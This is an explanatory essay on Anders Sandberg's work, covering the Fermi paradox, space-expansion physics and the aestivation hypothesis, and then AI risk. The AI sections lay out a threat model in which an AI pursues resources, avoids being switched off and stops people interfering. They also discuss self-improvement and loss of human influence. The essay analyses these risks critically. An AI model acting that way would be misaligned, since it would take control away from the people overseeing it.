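The 38% mostly reflects the assumed curve for fl. With the other six factors at the middle of their ranges, their product is about 3,000, so N drops below 10⁻¹⁰ when fl is below roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The curve gives that a probability of 39%. The result depends much more on the curve's width than on its centre. Sandberg and colleagues raised the median by ten orders of magnitude and the result changed little, but with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would be under 1%. Nobody has measured that width, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But justifying a narrow curve would require knowing roughly how easily life starts, which nobody does. That uncertainty is enough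 to support the main conclusion, that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone.

The estimates so far leave out the silence itself. Sandberg and colleagues added it in four ways:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
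| No civilization using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No one has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

### Does the silence predict extinction?

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops almost every planet from producing a civilization visible across space. Humanity has already passed the filter if it is the origin of life, but probably not if it is self-destruction.

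Sandberg and colleagues think the silence is weak evidence about extinction. When a product turns out smaller than expected, the factor most likely to be responsible is the one that could most easily have been tiny. Here that is fl, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, whose median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷ depending on the evidence used. The median of L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, never falls by much more than half. They acknowledge that this reassurance would fail if fc, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turned out to be wildly uncertain too, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past factors to less than seven orders of magnitude. The discovery of life that began independently on another planet could narrow it that much.

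Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already examined how bad it would be to discover extraterrestrial life. They let r be the chance that a suitable planet develops life at the level of amoebas, s the chance that such life leads to a civilization like ours, and q the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. With perhaps 10²² suitable planets and no visible civilizations, 10²² × r × s × q should be no more than about 1. They compared several starting assumptions. If r, s and q are independent, finding primitive life elsewhere lowers the expected value of q, whether one spreads the initial probability evenly over their values or over their orders of magnitude. This supports Hanson and Bostrom, who argued that finding alien life would be bad news. But if the three are always equal, because some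 universes are better at producing complexity, finding life raises the expected value of q.

Verendel and Häggström's third assumption, that r, s and q are equal, also challenges the 2018 argument. Under this assumption, silence alone implies that each is below about one in 20 million, including our own chance of a great future. Sandberg and colleagues treat their factors as independent. They did test two sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions, and found modest effects, but neither links the origin of life to the survival of civilizations. Perfect correlation is hard to believe, because the chemistry of the first cell has no obvious connection with whether a species survives its own weapons. Verendel and Häggström themselves call it a bit too extreme.

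A harder objection is that our own existence may be evidence that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues discount life's early appearance on Earth as such evidence because of an observation selection effect, since only planets where life began in time have observers. But some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, under which people should reason as if drawn at random from all possible observers. Hypotheses that predict more observers then gain weight. If life starts on one suitable planet in ten, there should be a trillion times as many observers as if it starts on one in ten trillion, so the first hypothesis gains a trillion times as much weight. This would nearly erase the low end of the curve for fl, and the silence would again be evidence that the later factors, including survival, are low. Verendel and Häggström follow Bostrom in not counting our existence as evidence,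 but say the question is unsettled. As with the anthropic shadow, the reassuring answer depends on a disputed rule about what observers may infer from being alive.

### Eternity in Six Hours

The highest figures in the table, 99.6% and 85%, assume that an older civilization could have spread this far. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that it could even have come from another galaxy. They use exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows without predicting when anyone will build it. They assume that people can eventually reproduce anything found in nature, including self-copying machines and intelligence, and can automate any task.

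Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the captured energy lifts rock into space, where factories turn half of it into more solar collectors, which beam back energy to lift more rock. Processing takes five years, but growth is exponential, so the whole planet is dismantled after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of independent collectors around the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick at the planet's orbital distance.

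The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes, but a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, which suggests that much lighter replicators are possible. The guns supply the launch speed, so the probe needs fuel only to stop.

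| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Energy of the probes (joules) | Time at full solar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
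| None; cosmic expansion slows it | 99% | 1 kilogram | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 9 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

The launch times are based on a swarm that converts a third of the Sun's output and guns that lose half the energy they receive. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their weakest assumptions. Fuel mass grows exponentially as efficiency falls. If the fusion rocket were half as efficient, each probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes instead of 15. The plan would still be feasible, but collecting the energy for the launches would take about seven weeks instead of six hours.

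Dust is a more serious hazard, because at 99% of light speed a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 30 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and they allow for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. Their estimate assumes unshielded probes with a frontal area of only one square centimetre. That is conceivable for a 5-kilogram probe, but a 15-tonne probe would have to be a rod about 19 kilometres long, even if it were as dense as iron. The heavier probes would therefore need shielding, which the estimate doesn't include.

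*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post whose author rebuilt the Mercury model, calls the first step, dismantling the planet, unlikely and explores using asteroids instead. Sandberg returned to the subject in a 2026 talk, *How Fast Can We Build a Dyson Sphere?* Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that exploratory engineering has had successes. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes, and notes that hardly anyone has studied how long such technologies would take to develop.

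If humans could do this, so could others. Civilizations travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from any of 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million if they had left five billion years ago. A general lack of interest is a harder explanation for the silence to accept, because even if most civilizations preferred to stay at home, every group within every one of them would have to do so. Some groups might leave to escape a dominant one, which might send out probes first to stop them. Aliens who wanted to hide, however, could do so fairly easily.

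### Waiting for a colder universe

Before the 2018 paper, Sandberg had proposed that older civilizations might exist but be asleep, or "aestivating" (the summer equivalent of hibernating). In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather resources early, then wait until the universe is colder.

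Their reason is Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid erasing most of its results by running calculations reversibly, but it still has to correct errors, and that means erasing bits. Space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, its temperature should fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years and then stay there. A joule would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. At that rate the mass of the Earth could power more computing than burning the entire observable universe now.

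In practice, a civilization would gain much less, because near the final temperature, getting rid of the heat from a single erasure would take about 100 quadrillion years. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ degrees more realistic. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain would then be a factor of about 300 million.

For this to explain the silence, some civilizations must have matured long before ours, spread widely, kept their members in agreement and held their territory against rivals. At least some of them must also choose to wait, and their waiting must be almost invisible. This last condition makes the idea partly testable, because a sleeping civilization would still try to avoid losing resources. If it valued dark matter, for instance, it might steer galaxies away from collisions. Moving a single galaxy over a billion years would give off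 about 500 trillion times the Sun's power, and astronomers see nothing like that.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physical argument for waiting. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly. They object that it assumes a computer can only dump its entropy (disorder) into the background radiation of space. The present universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and can also absorb entropy. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the cold body, until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is (Smax − S)/ln 2, where S is the matter's current entropy and Smax is the most it could hold. This number does not depend on the temperature of space, so a civilization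 gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

A civilization would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all the order in it. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the cooling background is a further reason to seize matter, which would probably make advanced civilizations easier to see. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that ordered matter could be used to erase information, but assumed that making it would usually take work. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe already contains huge amounts of it, which seems to refute the original reason for sleeping now. The 2018 paper also removes much of the need for the hypothesis, because an empty sky no longer requires a special explanation.

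### Grand Futures and whose future it is

These calculations belong to a larger project. In a 1999 essay, Sandberg worked out how energy, waste heat and signal delays would limit "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets or larger. In November 2016 he decided to bring such work together in a book, *Grand Futures*, about what physics would allow a civilization to achieve if it survived. When he discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the draft ran to 1,400 pages, even though friends had persuaded him to drop a first third on solving the world's present problems. In 2023 the podcast *Hear This Idea* described the book as upcoming, and the Foresight Institute lists a 2024 talk called "The Path to Grand Futures". The book still seems to have been unpublished in 2026.

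Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". Knowing what is possible also reveals deadlines, such as the point in a few hundred billion years when cosmic expansion will put other galaxy clusters permanently out of reach. He also suggests that new kinds of value may yet appear, much as justice became possible only with minds that could understand it, and that people today might be like slime that takes photosynthesis for the highest good. In the University of Oxford's *Silence in the sky*, he says that if humanity is alone, "we have an enormous moral responsibility", since no one else could decide what becomes of the universe.

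Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to basing the study of existential risk on visions like this. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the far future. They cite the aestivation paper as part of the reasoning that future minds could be numerous enough to outweigh everyone alive. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Yet if "existential risk" includes the loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth would count as a catastrophe if technology stopped advancing. Cremer and Kemp want researchers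 to study extinction risk separately from the ethics of different futures, and to let the public help decide which risks are worth taking.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Sandberg. He prefers open-ended futures and distrusts any that require everyone to do the same thing. The possibilities he describes include leaving half the Earth as wilderness and running a software humanity on solar panels in part of the Sahara. He puts off the question of what makes a future good until late in the book. But the aestivation paper assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and someone who values an unspoiled planet or a modest life need not agree. Almost everyone has reason to prevent extinction, even without considering the galaxies humanity might settle. Those galaxies matter when deciding how much the living should give up to reduce a small risk, and the answer depends heavily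 on whether one counts people who might never exist.

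## Advanced AI, self-improvement and human autonomy

On 16 November 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences published Sandberg's essay *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"). It is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build better AI, which is then better at that research. Sandberg restates an argument for why this is dangerous. The argument took shape in discussions he joined among futurists in the 1990s and later at FHI.

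### The danger argument

An AI could pursue almost any goal with great energy and intelligence. Whatever the goal, it would usually help to acquire resources, avoid being stopped and stay in existence. A more intelligent system can also affect the world on a larger scale, and most goals, pursued far enough, would do humanity great harm. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, for example, would have no reason to hate anyone, but it could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. If it were capable enough, it would have reason to take the land and electricity that people need and to stop them from interfering.

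The point about resources and self-preservation is the strongest part of the argument, because it holds for nearly any open-ended goal. It is weaker for a limited goal, such as proving a single theorem and then stopping. The premise that an AI could have any goal shows only that harmful goals are possible. Developers do not pick goals at random, so the argument also depends on training failing fairly often to produce the goals they intended.

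Self-improvement could shorten the time available to notice such a failure. Sandberg writes that it speeds up the change from a world where people can easily outwit AI to one where AI is far more capable, and that whoever is ahead might then win everything. He considers this one of the more likely global disasters involving AI, though not the only one. Competition increases the danger, because those who believe they must win the race to keep control of their own future have a strong motive to sacrifice safety for speed. The unilateralist's curse also increases it, because the developer most optimistic about the risks will tend to go first.

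Sandberg's worry about misuse applies even without superintelligence, because AI already extends what people can do, including people who want to cause harm. His examples are the jihadist group Boko Haram, hackers and authoritarian states. He also mentions that viruses designed by AI have been shown to work. The study he links to used viruses that infect bacteria, not people, so it demonstrates a method rather than a weapon.

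Sandberg advises Swedish decision-makers to take the warnings of AI company leaders seriously and to plan for a radically different world once AI builds better AI. He says people in politics and finance assume that nobody means what they say, so they treat a company leader's warning about their own product as a tactic. He thinks policymakers in Washington and Beijing are starting to realise that the warnings are sincere, but those in Brussels are not. Sincere people can still be wrong, so a government that accepts his point also has to look at the evidence.

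### How far self-improvement has come

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but few took the idea seriously while AI could barely write a simple program. In the 2020s language models went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole software projects, including testing.

Sandberg reports that the share of research projects led by AI at the developer Anthropic rose from 1% in January 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's September post instead gives a figure of under 1% for February and describes the 26% as a share of research and development work, done under human supervision. The company estimated that share from ratings by its own models. Sandberg also cites an assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for the claim that Anthropic's researchers had doubled the speed at which its models improve since October 2025.

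These two figures measure different things. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else continued at the old pace, research would go only about 35% faster (1/0.74 = 1.35). A doubling must therefore have other causes too, such as AI helping with the work that people still lead, or more chips and staff. Sandberg warns that more code does not always mean more progress, because it is easy to write too much of it. He is impressed by how easily the approach can grow, since a company can start another AI researcher in the cloud cheaply and within moments, without recruiting anyone.

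Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long because better AI does the work. The total time is then 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, although physical limits would eventually end the process. If each generation instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers improve, progress slows down even with full automation. The share of research that AI leads does not distinguish these cases. A lasting rise in the speed of improvement would be better evidence of an explosion, unless spending on chips explained it.

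### When software is the bottleneck

Sandberg had worked on the speed of such a transition with the researcher Carl Shulman in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), where "singularity" means the runaway change that self-improving AI might cause. Some forecasters had argued that computers would soon match the brain's processing power and that the software would follow within a couple of decades. Sceptics replied that the software might take much longer. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that if the sceptics are right, human-level AI will arrive later but more abruptly, because hardware will keep getting cheaper while the software remains unsolved.

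For example, suppose a computer able to run one human-level AI costs a million dollars today, but the software is still 15 years away. At the rate that Sandberg and Bostrom used for supercomputers in their 2008 roadmap, a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, a million dollars will by then buy enough hardware to run about 11,000 copies. All of them could start work on AI research at once. Society would get much more warning if hardware were the last piece to arrive, as is also true of brain emulation, a rival route to machine intelligence.

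So far, hardware has not sat idle. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, attribute many of the recent gains in AI mainly to larger models and more data, which require more computing power. That has given the public several years of experience with weaker systems. But they also report that better software has halved the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012, a 64-fold reduction over four years. Other improvements, such as better prompts and access to tools, are made after training. Most of those studied improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, often for less than 1% of the cost. If automated researchers found many such improvements quickly, developers could apply them to all the chips already installed. Part of the 2010 argument therefore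 still holds, even though the bottleneck has mostly been hardware.

Sandberg and Bostrom conducted two FHI surveys of conference participants. At a 2008 meeting on global catastrophic risks, the median estimates for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI and 19% from any cause. At a 2011 meeting on machine intelligence, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, though only 35 people answered and they had all chosen to attend.

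### Law, Liberty and Leviathan

Suppose that developers solve the problems above, and AI safely does what people want. Sandberg calls this first-order alignment. He argues that society also needs second-order alignment, meaning AI that fits well into human societies and institutions. This is a theme of *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a book he has co-written and whose argument he presented in a talk for the Foresight Institute. ("Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

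Sandberg argues that institutions such as laws, markets and even queues help people live in peace and prosper despite their limited minds and difficulty coordinating. A queue, for instance, settles who goes next without anyone comparing everybody's needs. He treats institutions as tools for thinking that cultures have evolved. He relies on extended cognition, the view that thinking can take place partly outside the head, as when someone uses a notebook as a memory. If institutions extend human thinking, he reasons, software can extend it too, so AI can take over parts of what institutions do. He calls this the continuity thesis.

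Institutions have always depended on the actions of autonomous people. Once AI can do this work better, material welfare may no longer require individual autonomy, which would shift, in Sandberg's words, "from essential to merely optional".

The continuity thesis is easier to accept for a queue than for a court. Although the thesis shows that software could do the reasoning, it does not follow that software should have a court's authority. Software might predict very accurately what a good judge would decide, but a court also has to get the losing side to accept the decision, and has to answer for it if it is wrong.

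### A market that no longer needs choices

A market for bread shows how the change might happen. No planner knows how much rye bread a town will want, but each customer knows a little about her own wishes, each baker knows his own costs, and prices combine this knowledge. This works only if customers are free to refuse a loaf and bakers are free to raise prices or open rival shops. Stockholm University's *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a research project that lists Sandberg as a member, describes the free market as a computation carried out by free individuals. Legal principles such as equality before the law, the ban on theft and the duty to keep promises protected that computation, so they also made societies richer.

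Now suppose that customers let AI assistants do their shopping. The assistants learn what people like and find better bread for less money. Bakers use AI to negotiate with them, and eventually the two sides' systems share forecasts instead of haggling, because it is more efficient. Finally, one system plans all the baking and delivery. At every stage the AI has done what its users asked, and everyone eats better. But the freedom to refuse a loaf or open a shop no longer helps to produce bread, so people would be just as well fed if it were abolished.

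Sandberg expects AI to change the balance between economies of scale, mental labour and transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals. This would not necessarily lead to one central planner. If AI lowers the cost of trading with strangers, small firms could do well because they would no longer need to be large to avoid transaction costs. If it lowers the cost of managing a huge organisation even more, the largest organisations would have the advantage. The argument about autonomy depends less on which of these happens than on whether people still make the decisions.

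An economist in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek would object that people often discover what they want only by choosing. Some freedom would therefore remain productive, because a planner who abolished choice would lose information needed to plan well. This is a good reason to expect people to keep everyday choices, such as which bread to buy, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep any power over the system, since a planner can learn from customers' choices without letting customers overrule its decisions.

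In its project description, Stockholm University asks whether society should discard liberty and dignity if they are no longer useful for economic output, and calls the conclusion that it should "seemingly unattractive". Anyone who values liberty for its own sake will reject that conclusion. But freedoms that also made countries rich had powerful defenders who cared mainly about the money, and those defenders might lose interest once those freedoms no longer raise output.

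### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably content. If AI supplies the labour and most of the revenue, that pressure weakens, much as it does in some states that rely on oil revenue. Losses of human influence in one area can also spread, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence permanently without any AI seizing power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

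Both arguments rest on the claim that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues focus on who ends up in control. Sandberg adds a question about law and values and gives more weight to the possible benefits. He asks whether humanity can have much better coordination "without losing a liveable niche".

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher describes one way the protection could disappear. Institutions often avoid breaking the law because an employee might refuse an order or report it to the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if commanded to. A fully automated institution has no such employees. First-order alignment could make this worse, because an AI that perfectly obeyed whoever was in charge would never refuse. Developers could train it to decline illegal orders, but someone would still have to decide which orders are illegal, which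 is an institutional question.

Bullock and colleagues warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the state too strong or too weak to keep a society free. By AGI they mean a system as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could give the state such powers of surveillance and control that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", or it could empower companies and private groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy and becomes an "absent Leviathan". They recommend privacy-protecting technology, meaningful human oversight within agencies, rules that can adapt, and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

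These measures would help with only some of Sandberg's worries. The corridor is a balance between state and society that could survive even if AI ran both sides. A ministry's AI systems might check those of a citizens' group effectively while hardly any humans understood the dispute.

Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, describes a bleaker possibility in which AGI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and causes human productivity to collapse. He compares this to what colonialism did to indigenous cultures. He treats it as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

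### Will alignment fail first, or will institutions adapt?

Some critics would say that second-order alignment is less urgent, because first-order alignment may fail outright and leave no institutions to fit AI into. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes growing concern that AI could wipe out humanity fairly soon, as a handful of developers race each other towards self-improving systems.

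This objection is strong when first-order alignment is much less likely to succeed than second-order alignment. Let f be the chance that first-order alignment succeeds, and s the chance that second-order alignment succeeds if first-order alignment does. A good outcome needs both, so its probability is f × s. If f is 10% and s is 50%, raising f by one percentage point makes a good outcome half a percentage point more likely, while raising s by one point adds only a tenth of a point. Someone that pessimistic about first-order alignment should work on it unless progress on second-order alignment is at least five times easier. If f and s are equal, a point gained on either is equally valuable.

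Sandberg can reply from his own essay, which lists racing as one reason developers neglect safety. Whether they race depends partly on laws, treaties and markets, so better institutions could raise f as well as s. This reply helps little if the transition takes only a year or two, because institutions could hardly improve in time.

Optimists make the opposite objection, that institutions will adapt as they have before. Bullock and colleagues note that liberal government arose during the scientific and technological acceleration of the 17th and 18th centuries. Retired people are another encouraging example, since democracies protect them and pay them pensions even though most produce little for the market.

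The usual concern is that AI will advance faster than governments can respond. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares legislatures to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise talking tree who needs a day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the subject, but he also says that governments often have good reasons to be slow. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise warns that change could outrun institutions and erode trust in democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, a law that needed three years to pass would take effect after 60 years' worth of progress.

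AI could also speed up government, but better information is not enough. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

Another reply works even if change is slow. Institutions adapt to the people and pressures they depend on. Workers won many of their rights when employers needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and military service. If AI supplies these things instead, institutions may adapt by becoming very efficient without becoming good for people. The younger people who run society have a reason to look after pensioners, since they expect to grow old themselves, but no AI has that reason to look after humans. This seems to be the best argument for second-order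 alignment, though it leaves open how far votes and property rights could protect people who were no longer economically important.

### Physical limits and reliability

Sandberg is nevertheless hopeful. In a September 2026 interview, IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026*, the host introduces him as someone who thinks the problems can be solved and the future is full of potential. This is compatible with the essay he published two months later, because a serious danger can still be avoidable. Sandberg also says in the interview that people think about the future through familiar images, and that the killer robot from *The Terminator* is a poor picture of AI risk.

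Physical limits may slow AI development. Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), a July interview with Sandberg, covers energy, data centres and waste heat as bottlenecks. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If nuclear-powered computers used 1,200 terawatts, their waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. That much power is 60 times what humanity uses today, but only six doublings away. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis in which Epoch AI identified power supply and chip production as the most immediate constraints, but still expected training runs 10,000 times larger than those of the time to be feasible by 2030. Such limits slow the building of new machines much more than they slow software improvements on existing ones,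 and recursive self-improvement could be fastest in software.

Sandberg also hopes that AI will become much more reliable. He told the Future of Life Institute that once error rates fall below a certain threshold, engineers can combine unreliable processes into one that fails far less often. The mathematician John von Neumann proved a result of this kind for electronic circuits in the 1950s. In the simplest version, three systems vote and the majority wins. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

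3p² − 2p³

If three systems each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. A majority vote among three such groups lowers this to about 0.2%. But if each system is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more systems makes it worse. Adding systems helps only if each is wrong less than 50% of the time, and the threshold is lower if the vote-counting can also fail.

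Sandberg says humanity would ideally become "a kind of cyborg civilization", in which superintelligence helps guide and coordinate people while their preferences and debates shape the system. Redundancy could make such a system more dependable, but only against errors its parts do not share. If nine copies of one model all make the same mistake in 1% of cases, no vote among them can bring the error rate below 1%. Nor would voting correct a harmful goal that training had given every copy. Safety would then have to come from systems built in different ways, or from people who still have the knowledge and power to overrule the copies.
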